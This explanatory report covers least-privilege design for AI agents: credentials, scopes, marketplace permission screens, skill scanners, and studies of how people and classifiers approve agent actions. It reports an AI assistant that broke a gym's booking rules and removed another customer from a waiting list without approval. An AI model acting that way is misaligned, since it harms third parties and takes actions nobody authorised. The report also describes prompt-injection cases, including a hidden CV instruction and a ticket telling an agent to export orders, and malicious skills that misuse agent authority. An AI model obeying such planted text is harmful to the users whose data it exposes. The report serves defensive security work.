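# Least-privilege access for AI agents: identity, credentials and network limits beneath a marketplace's permission screen

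## What is least privilege, and why is it hard for AI agents?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should hold only the rights needed for the current task, and only until the task ends. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, databases and staff accounts for about fifty years. It now also applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often without anyone approving each step.

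*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with international partners, begins its list of agent risks with privilege. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports what commenters told the US government about securing agents. The commenters widely agreed that the established principles still apply but need adapting.

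### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions such as running a search, querying a database or sending an email. The model receives a description of each tool and uses one by writing a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Separate software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. The harness also connects the model to its instructions and to the machine where the work runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf.

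Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A single connector can expose many tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

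Organisations often install agents from a marketplace, a platform's or community's catalogue of agents, plugins, connectors and skills. The marketplace or platform shows a permission screen, where someone grants, switches off or confirms what the agent may do.

Suppose an online shop installs a customer-support agent this way to read customers' tickets, look up their orders and draft replies for staff to check. The permission screen lists a ticket system, an order system and an email service, and a manager switches all three on. But the order system can also issue refunds and export customer records in bulk, the ticket system can delete tickets, and the email service can write to any address outside the company. The job requires none of this, and the manager did not want the agent to do it. Whether the agent can do it anyway depends partly on the screen and partly on things the screen may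 not show.

### Who is acting, and what it may do

Security engineers use "principal" for any entity that can hold rights and be held accountable for its actions, such as a person, a service or an agent. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the request is allowed. The order system can correctly identify the support agent and still let it refund every order if someone gave the agent too many rights.

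A credential is a secret or signed token that proves identity or carries rights, such as a password, an API key (a long secret string that a program presents to a service) or an access token. Some credentials work for anyone who has them. Surapani and colleagues note that this is true of an ordinary API key, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from somebody who copied the key.

A role is a named bundle of rights that a principal can take on. For example, the shop might define a "support reader" role that can only view orders. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one application use another service on a person's behalf. Its access tokens carry scopes, which are labels for the kinds of access the service granted. Scopes tend to be coarse. A scope such as "email.send" permits sending email but does not specify the recipient, subject or task.

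OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises people setting up services that a tool connection "is not permission to use every capability it exposes." A service will generally do whatever the credential it receives allows, so this limit works only if something enforces it.

### The principles from 1975

The classic statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that set out eight design principles. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their example uses human airline agents. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that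 a police request for it has to go to the right level of management.

Nobody in that example intends harm. Saltzer and Schroeder valued least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accident and error. It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and its designers should be wary of storing the results of earlier checks. If a system checks a clerk's right to a file at nine and stores the result, it will keep providing the file after a manager withdraws that right at noon. In the shop, the order system must check each lookup and each export, instead of allowing everything after one successful login. The place where such a check happens is called an enforcement point.

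The 1975 list also includes fail-safe defaults, which means refusing everything except what a rule permits. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because users soon complain when an administrator forgets to permit something they need. In a system that allows everything not forbidden, a forgotten prohibition causes no visible problem and can go unnoticed for years.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that many commercial systems of their day had features that prevented slips but could not stop a determined user, and that it would be a mistake to claim such systems offered any security. A toggle on a permission screen can be tested the same way, by checking whether anything blocks the call when the toggle is off.

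### The confused deputy

A program can pass every check and still do harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had a licence to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

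The compiler was allowed to access that file even though the user was not. It ran with authority from both the user who started it and the engineers who licensed it, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Security engineers now call a program a "confused deputy" if someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf.

Least privilege would have helped only in part. Limiting the compiler's licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the output and destroyed it. Hardy hints at this when he notes that the statistics file needs protection too. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that points to one object and carries the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write the debugging output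 using only that capability. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass.

### Why agents strain these ideas

To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what the job requires. A phone app performs a fixed set of functions, so its maker can list the permissions they need and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent has no such code to review, because the model works out the steps as it goes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The only GitLab access the agent needs is to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The system could clear the agent's working memory and work out its permissions afresh, which is safe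 but loses useful context. Or it could keep the memory and adjust the permissions while the memory contains possibly hostile text from the web page.

Plans also change mid-task, and Zhang, Su and colleagues argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) that this soon makes fixed, hand-written access policies inadequate. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is approved and the price is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have recognised that this was a new commitment and asked first. Conventional software would have stopped because its rules did not cover renewal.

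Nobody can list in advance which orders the support agent will have to look up, and fitting its rights exactly to each task is a research problem. But when an agent has a narrow job, the shop can identify some rights that no task will ever use, such as exporting the customer list. Removing those rights is ordinary administration.

Another difficulty is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's input as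 a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully cure the problem.

Anyone can write a ticket to the shop, and a ticket might tell the agent to export all orders and email the file to an outside address. The customer has no right to do either, but the agent's credentials may allow both, and then the order system and the email service each receive a valid request. Hardy's compiler was misused in the same way, but that attacker had to learn the name of a secret file first.

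Training models to resist such instructions lowers the risk, but it is a weak security boundary. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails. Designers also cannot simply forbid agents to act on what they read. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and an agent summarising one GitLab issue may be right to follow a link to another.

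David C prefers fixed limits outside the model, and cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. While reading a customer's ticket, the support agent could then look up only that customer's orders.

Responsibility is also divided among more parties than in older systems. Surapani and colleagues observe that the person who requests a task, the actor that chooses each action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. In the shop, a support worker types "triage these tickets". A model on an AI company's servers chooses the calls, a harness on the marketplace's platform holds the access token, and the order system belongs to another firm. That firm's software may receive only the token with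 each call. The worker's instruction would not help much either, because it gives a goal without stating which operations, records or recipients are allowed, or when the permission ends. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as a request for authorisation and never as the authorisation itself.

An AI agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. In August 2026 ASD drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. By this account, the booking system did not enforce the gym's time limit against the assistant, and it let one customer's software change another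 customer's place on the waiting list.

### The four layers beneath the screen

What the support agent can do, whatever its permission screen displays, depends on four things underneath.

- Identity is the principal that the agent acts as. If the agent acts as the manager who installed it, each service sees the manager and allows whatever the manager may do. An account of the agent's own can start with no rights at all.
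- Rights are what the roles and scopes attached to that identity permit at each service. The order system can let the agent read orders and refuse it refunds and exports.
- Credentials are the secrets and tokens within the agent's reach. A narrow role does little good if an administrator's API key sits in a file that the agent can open.
- The network layer decides where data can go. Network egress is the traffic that leaves the agent's environment for other systems, and an agent with egress to the whole internet may be able to send out customer records without touching the email service.

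A permission screen may change some of these settings, or it may only change which tools the harness offers the model.

OpenAI measures the result by the blast radius, the harm still possible after all enforced limits are counted. It applies this measure to an agent much like the shop's, one that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring a person's approval before any message goes out limits sending, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another path the company left open.

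## What does a marketplace's permission screen control?

Which system blocks an agent's request when a permission toggle is off depends on the marketplace. For plugins from ChatGPT's directory, ChatGPT itself usually blocks the request. For an agent that a buyer installs from AWS Marketplace into the buyer's own cloud account, that account blocks it. On ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, there may be no such system, because an installed skill can do whatever the agent can.

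### ChatGPT's plugin directory

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's App Directory with a Plugin Directory on 9 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). An app connects ChatGPT to an outside service such as Slack or Google Drive. A plugin can bundle several apps with skills, which are written instructions for a task. If the online shop ran its support agent in ChatGPT, a manager might install one customer-support plugin containing the ticket, order and email apps and a skill for sorting tickets.

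Installing a plugin does not give the agent access to any of those services. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* states that installation cannot bypass the permissions set by the workspace or by the provider, the company that runs the outside service. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes six settings that apply between installing the plugin and the agent's first email.

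| Setting | What it changes | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin installation | Whether members have the plugin and its skills | ChatGPT |
| App access by role | Which members can use the connection to a service | ChatGPT |
| OAuth approval | What the access token allows at the service | The provider |
| Action controls | Which reads and writes ChatGPT can carry out | ChatGPT |
| New-actions rule | Whether actions that the app gains later start switched on | ChatGPT |
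| App permissions | When ChatGPT asks a person before acting | ChatGPT, which waits for the answer |

Administrators can set app access by role only on the Enterprise and Edu plans. On the Business plan, they can only switch an app on or off for everyone. Apps are on by default in Business, so a small company on that plan has to find and switch off the ones it doesn't want. In Enterprise and Edu, new plugins and apps are generally off by default, except for a starter set that new workspaces receive.

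When a member connects an account, the provider shows what access ChatGPT is requesting and, if the member agrees, issues an OAuth token with those scopes. Some actions in Microsoft's email, calendar, Teams and SharePoint apps also need a Microsoft administrator to approve them for the whole organisation. Microsoft's confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. Permissions can only be removed beforehand, in ChatGPT, and a permission that an action requires stays in the request until someone disables every action that needs it.

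Action controls let the manager leave order lookups on and switch refunds off, if the order app offers that choice. Some apps do not, so the manager can only allow or refuse the whole app. The new-actions rule can enable all new actions, enable only new reads, or disable all new actions. Enabling only new reads could still allow exports of customer records, because an export action that the order system's maker added later might well count as a read.

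The last setting, with choices from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", only controls when ChatGPT asks before using access that the app already has, according to OpenAI. It looks more like a permission than the other settings do, but it doesn't grant or remove any access. How much protection the question gives depends on the person answering it.

These app permissions also apply only to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Workspace Agents, which members build for their colleagues, have their own controls. The builder decides which app actions the agent can use and when it asks for approval, subject to the workspace policies that OpenAI describes in *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. A manager who set every app to "Always ask" would still need to check the support agent's own settings.

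Some labels are easy to misread. An administrator can choose which roles automatically get a plugin that contains only skills, but once the plugin is on for the workspace, other eligible members can use it even when their role shows "Disabled". Disabling an app can also leave its plugin installed, and any skills that do not need the app can keep working.

Empty lists can also cause mistakes because their effect depends on the setting. An empty list of allowed Google Drive shared drives blocks all of them. An empty list of allowed email domains lets members connect accounts from any domain. Clearing the lists of Microsoft Teams groups removes the restrictions those lists imposed. Only the Drive setting follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying access unless someone has permitted it.

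### What a switched-off setting stops

The toggles still offer some protection. Suppose a customer's ticket contains hidden instructions to refund every order. If the manager has disabled the refund action, the model may still try to use it, but ChatGPT does not make it available through that app. This protection works even if the model does not recognise the attack.

Content restrictions can be finer than an OAuth scope. An Enterprise administrator can let ChatGPT read one shared drive but not another, or exclude Outlook messages that carry a chosen sensitivity label, even when the member's own account can open them. But the Drive control cannot exclude a single folder or file, and the Outlook control does not check labels inside attachments.

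Refusing a scope blocks more than disabling an action does. If the email token does not permit sending, the email service rejects the request whether it comes from ChatGPT, another program on the same platform or a thief with a copy of the token. The shop should therefore disable any action the agent will never need and, where the provider allows it, refuse the matching scope too.

This account relies on OpenAI's description of its own product, and even if that description is accurate, administrators can make configuration mistakes. OpenAI tells them to have a member request one permitted item and one restricted item after each change. The test takes little effort and checks whether the restricted item is actually refused, whereas a saved setting shows only what someone intended.

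### AWS Marketplace

AWS Marketplace is the software catalogue of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *AI agent products* describes two ways to use an agent from the catalogue. The buyer can call an agent that the vendor hosts, or run the agent in the buyer's own AWS environment as a container, which packages the program with what it needs to run. When the vendor hosts the agent, the buyer mainly controls which data and credentials it gives the vendor. When the buyer runs the container, the settings of the buyer's AWS account limit what the agent can do.

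The AWS API MCP Server, a connector that lets agents use AWS's own services, is an example of the container route. AWS added it to the marketplace in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). Buyers who subscribe get the software and instructions, then configure the authentication method, the network settings and the roles in IAM (identity and access management), the AWS system that controls what each principal may do.

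The container runs on AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, which takes on what AWS calls an execution role to run the agent. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives a sample of each of the role's two parts. The trust policy sets who may take on the role, which in the sample is only the AgentCore service acting for the buyer's account. The permissions policy lists what the role allows, and the sample covers the basics of running an agent, such as fetching the container image, writing logs and calling AI models.

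The sample includes no right to read a database. An agent with only this role could not read orders the shop kept in an AWS database that relied on IAM, even if instructions in a hostile ticket led the model to try. If the shop instead attached an administrator's role to get the agent working quickly, the agent could do nearly everything the administrator could, and the marketplace listing would look the same.

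Even the sample grants some permissions that are broader than one agent is likely to need. It allows fetching images from any repository in the account's region and calling any foundation model on AWS's model service. It also allows an operation that issues an access token for any user identifier the caller supplies, without verifying a token from an identity provider. AWS advises customers on the same page to deny that operation in production if their application has signed user tokens available, but the sample doesn't deny it.

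The buyer normally supplies the role. *I tried subscribing to Terraform MCP Server on AWS Marketplace*, a walkthrough by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, has the buyer subscribe, open the deployment guide and then create an IAM role for the agent. But if a feature called role manager is on in the account, AgentCore attaches a role automatically, and a buyer who wants a different one has to choose "Customize". Since November 2025, vendors have also been able to fill in part of the form by defining environment variables, the named settings a program reads when it starts, which then appear already completed in the buyer's console (AWS, 2025).

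AWS's *Integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* leaves buyers to set up least-privilege access and configure the network themselves. They may have to work out the necessary rights without much help. For an AgentCore container, AWS asks sellers to submit the image, documentation, usage examples, support contacts and pricing, but does not separately ask for the IAM rights the agent needs. Careful vendors will list those rights in the documentation, but others may recommend a broad role because broad roles produce fewer support calls.

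### ClawHub

OpenClaw runs on a machine its user controls and gets its skills from the ClawHub marketplace. A skill is a bundle of text instructions, sometimes with scripts. The user's main choice in the marketplace is whether to install a skill.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, found that skills are not isolated from the agent's authority. An installed skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists skill code that runs with the agent's permissions as a critical threat. If the shop added a ticket-summarising skill to an OpenClaw agent that held the order system's API key, the skill could use the key.

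A skill may declare the permissions it requests, and OpenClaw includes the declaration in its security audit of each release. This helps a reviewer notice when a summarising skill requests command-line access. However, according to Unit 42, nothing confines the skill to the permissions it declared. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub skills, proposed permission manifests, limits on which secrets a skill can reach, and a confirmation step for each action.

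OpenClaw's guidance assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator for each gateway, the OpenClaw service through which the agents run. It advises people who do not trust one another to use separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate machines or operating-system accounts. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports that the same documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first. That is reasonable advice for a programmer with one assistant, but a company that lets staff install skills freely would have to provide its own isolation.

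### Access that the settings leave in place

Suppose an employee of the shop connects an email account and approves both reading and sending. A month later, the manager switches off the send action in ChatGPT. ChatGPT stops sending email, but the token still has the scope that permits sending.

OpenAI describes provider approval, OAuth scopes and action settings as separate checks. Changing the rule for future actions does not withdraw consent the provider has already recorded, and changing an app permission does not disconnect the account. OpenAI says the member has to disconnect the account to end the access, and the provider may have its own control for unlinking it. Microsoft's organisation-wide grants are broader, since they apply to OpenAI's application across the customer's organisation and one request can cover several apps.

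As long as only ChatGPT holds the token and ChatGPT's action controls work, the token's extra scope goes unused. That scope becomes dangerous if someone steals the token, or if another feature can reach the same data under different settings.

ChatGPT used to have a feature of that second kind, which let some apps copy a service's content into a search index in advance so that ChatGPT could answer faster. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* warned administrators that restricting an app's direct actions might not limit what ChatGPT retrieved from the index. An administrator who stopped ChatGPT from opening files in Google Drive could still have found their contents in its answers. Likewise, choosing which content to sync might not restrict live actions. OpenAI has since withdrawn this syncing and tells administrators not to treat their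 old sync selections as evidence of what the live app can reach.

### Tools that change after approval

A permission screen records a decision about a tool as it was on the day someone approved it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes between local and remote tools. A company can read the code of a tool it installs locally and pin the version so that the code doesn't change. The operator of a remote tool, such as an MCP server hosted by someone else, can change the tool's behaviour at any time. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and recommends trying any others on fake data first.

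ChatGPT's new-actions rule deals with part of this problem. If the order system's connector gains a bulk-delete action, the rule can keep it switched off until an administrator has looked at it. But the rule doesn't apply if the operator keeps the name "look up order" and changes what the server does with the request. The operator can also change the instructions that an MCP server returns when a connection starts. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT uses these instructions to understand how the server's tools fit together.

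According to OpenAI, administrators can import a whole plugin marketplace from GitHub and have ChatGPT synchronise it every day. This delivers security fixes quickly, along with any other changes to the repository, so control over the repository matters as much as the original review of the plugins.

In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills in two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories a stranger could have taken over. Users had downloaded one of the skills 2,032 times, although the median was 25. The researchers registered the vacant account names to keep attackers out, and recommended that the marketplaces distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does.

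Direct distribution does not help if the skill fetches its instructions from elsewhere. Unit 42 examined a ClawHub skill that offered advice on banks and brokerages. On each use, the skill downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, each with a link that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time without altering the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

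### Code that ran before the prompt

Consent can also come too late. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks "Do you trust this folder?" when a developer opens a project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, security researchers and others sent Anthropic vulnerability reports about the product, three of which involved code that ran before the developer had agreed to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a colleague's proposed change. The project's settings file defines a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain moment. Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, before it displayed the question. An attacker who had put a hook in the file could therefore run a command on the developer's machine even if the developer answered "no". The other two reports had a similar structure.

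Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. The prompt had worked as designed, but Claude Code had acted before the user answered it. A buyer cannot see this flaw on a permission screen and would have to test for it, for example by opening a project with a harmless hook and checking whether the hook runs before anyone has clicked.

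### What listings and scans tell a buyer

When the settings give little protection, the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's information about the product. A ClawHub listing shows the publisher, versions, files, changelog, download counts and security scan result, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. OpenAI puts a "Verified" badge on some plugins after reviewing them for quality, reliability and usefulness, but says the badge does not replace a customer's own security review.

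Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and compared the results of the marketplaces' own scanners. The scanners had flagged 46.8 per cent of skills on ClawHub, 23.0 per cent on Skills.sh and 6.0 per cent on SkillsDirectory. Either many of the skills were dangerous or the scanners raised many false alarms.

The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag, though agreement would have pointed to real danger. Of 27,111 skills from Skills.sh that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

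They then checked flagged skills against the repositories containing them, since code that looks suspicious alone may make sense as part of a larger project. They drew 3,000 random pairs of skill and repository from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and a reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 had rated as risky, and could analyse 2,887 of them. A language model compared each skill with the documentation and code around it. The repository itself looked suspicious in 15 cases, or 0.52 per cent.

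The check dismissed most of the flags it covered. The paper's abstract says this cut the share of flagged skills to 0.52 per cent, which is more than the check can support. A respectable repository can contain a dangerous skill, and the researchers gave the model only extracts, at most three code files of 100 lines each. Two researchers also reviewed a sample by hand and judged all 18 repositories that were still online to be benign. This supports the idea that most flags are false alarms, but 18 is a small number. The check left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest rate of flags, because its skills come without a repository to compare them with.

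Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, do cover ClawHub. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners in the study. On 31 May 2026 they took the latest versions of 67,453 skills and compared three scanners:

- VirusTotal pools the results of about 70 antivirus engines.
- A static scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector judges, partly with a language model, what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do.

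Just over half the skills were flagged by at least one scanner, and 81.9 per cent of those were flagged by only one. 468 skills, or 0.69 per cent of the total, were flagged by all three.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. ClawHub's own automated review, which weighs all three results with other evidence, rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8 per cent of these. SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8 per cent, mostly because it had no result for the rest. Among the 25,504 skills that the review rated suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3 per cent and VirusTotal 12.7 per cent. A language model produced the review's verdicts and people have not confirmed them, so these figures show how far the tools agree but not which one is right.

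They do suggest how to read the 46.8 per cent. ClawHub uses "suspicious" for skills that a person should review before trusting, and 37.8 per cent of skills were in that group, while 0.3 per cent were in the malicious group. Other estimates of the malicious share fall between those two figures. *ClawdPwned* identified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious, about 2 per cent. Bitdefender, a security company that Unit 42 cites, put the share at about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. The samples, dates and definitions differ too much to average these figures.

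For an administrator trying to limit an agent's rights, SkillSpector's warnings may be more useful than ClawHub's verdict. The most common category of warning concerns least privilege and covers 9,641 skills. ClawHub gave a clean verdict to one skill that copies meeting notes to local files, but SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 because it uses the login session already open on the user's computer. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the skill works as described but needs a lot of access to do so.

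A buyer who reads only the headline verdict on an audit page can miss a risk described below it. ClawHub's *Clawdhub* (2026), an audit page from May, shows a pass and no findings for a skill whose set-up installs a software package from an outside registry, but the text underneath describes that step as "a significant supply chain risk". A month earlier, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) gave a different skill with the same kind of installation step a "suspicious" verdict with medium confidence, and advised checking where the package came from.

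Scanners also miss some malicious skills. After reports of malware in February 2026, ClawHub began screening skills and blocking downloads of any it judged malicious. Unit 42 examined the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that users could download. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. A third delivered similar malware in a package that some scanners would not fully process. The other two made money for their publishers by misusing the agent's authority, one through the paid financial recommendations and the other by pooling cryptocurrency from many users' agents to profit from the launch of a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42's employer sells protection against such threats, and the five cases don't show how many other malicious skills exist.

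OpenClaw has added scanners since then, including SkillSpector in June and one from the Chinese company Tencent. OpenClaw states that Tencent's scanner supplies evidence for the review and cannot block an installation by itself. According to NVIDIA, a separate scanner in the OpenClaw software on the user's machine blocks installation by default when it makes a critical finding. But ClawHub reviews a skill without running it, so the review cannot show what the skill will fetch later. Unit 42 recommends watching the agent's outbound connections after installation and investigating any destination that the skill's documentation does not mention.

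## How well do people judge permission requests?

Most of the recent evidence on how well people answer permission prompts comes from coding agents, which ask often and whose makers record the answers.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask its user before changing a file or running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. In this mode, a classifier handles most approvals, using a language model to decide whether to allow or block each action. By November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

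Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

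The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Testers blocked the command about 17 per cent of the time when they met it early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

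The testers were not risking their own work, and some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people rather than tracking anyone's attention over time. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in the experiment, although a classifier could have scored 100 per cent by blocking everything.

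Still, people guarding their own projects would have to do more than six times as well as these testers to match the classifier. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation either, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93 per cent. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but users who read every prompt would also approve most of them, because most requests are harmless.

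An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer judges requests. Suppose the online shop's staff answer 1,000 requests from the support agent, ten of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99 per cent. Someone who refused 30 at random would approve 97 per cent and probably let through at least nine of the ten harmful ones. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1 per cent of the requests it receives, and they count this in its favour. To measure people's judgement, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

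Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they don't approve everything they are asked about. But a developer may reject a plan because another design would be better, which has little to do with spotting danger.

The standing rules that users write are better evidence that they want the prompts to stop. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can delete files or run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules among OpenAI's own staff, and one configuration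 that always allowed Codex, the company's coding agent, to launch another copy of itself with no checks.

Some automatic approval may be a sensible change in how people supervise agents. Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting depends on the user noticing that something has gone wrong, and it comes too late for actions that can't be undone.

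Many developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7 per cent) said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. They may well do so, but the survey recorded only what people said about themselves.

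### Do people understand the question?

Careful reading doesn't help much if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in that file.

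Phone users had the same trouble earlier. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. Android then listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. In both groups 17 per cent paid attention to the list, and only 3 per cent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about its meaning. But a fifth of the laboratory group could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions, so the screen did help a minority.

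Later studies measure understanding and agreement separately. In a survey reported in *OAuthHub* (2026), between 91 and 97 per cent of participants understood that an ordinary OAuth approval would give Zoom, Uber or the note-taking app Notability full access to the data in question. They were more willing to approve a narrower request, which the usual screen did not offer. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) gave 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app and then a quiz. Among parents whose version let them continue whatever their score, 97.3 per cent of those who failed the quiz still consented.

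People do better when the request describes its consequences in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94 per cent of the required ones and blocked about 60 per cent of the rest.

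These participants told the two kinds of action apart far better than Anthropic's testers did, but the results are only loosely comparable. The participants answered only 18 questions, about money and messages instead of shell commands. Approving an extra action also wasn't always a mistake. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome.

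### Asking fewer and larger questions

If people scrutinise a plan more than a command, a designer might ask for one decision that covers many actions. Yan tested a version of this with another group of participants, who began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

Participants with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant asked, they said yes more often than participants without rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. It isn't clear why they said yes more often. Yan also added participants to this group after the random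 assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

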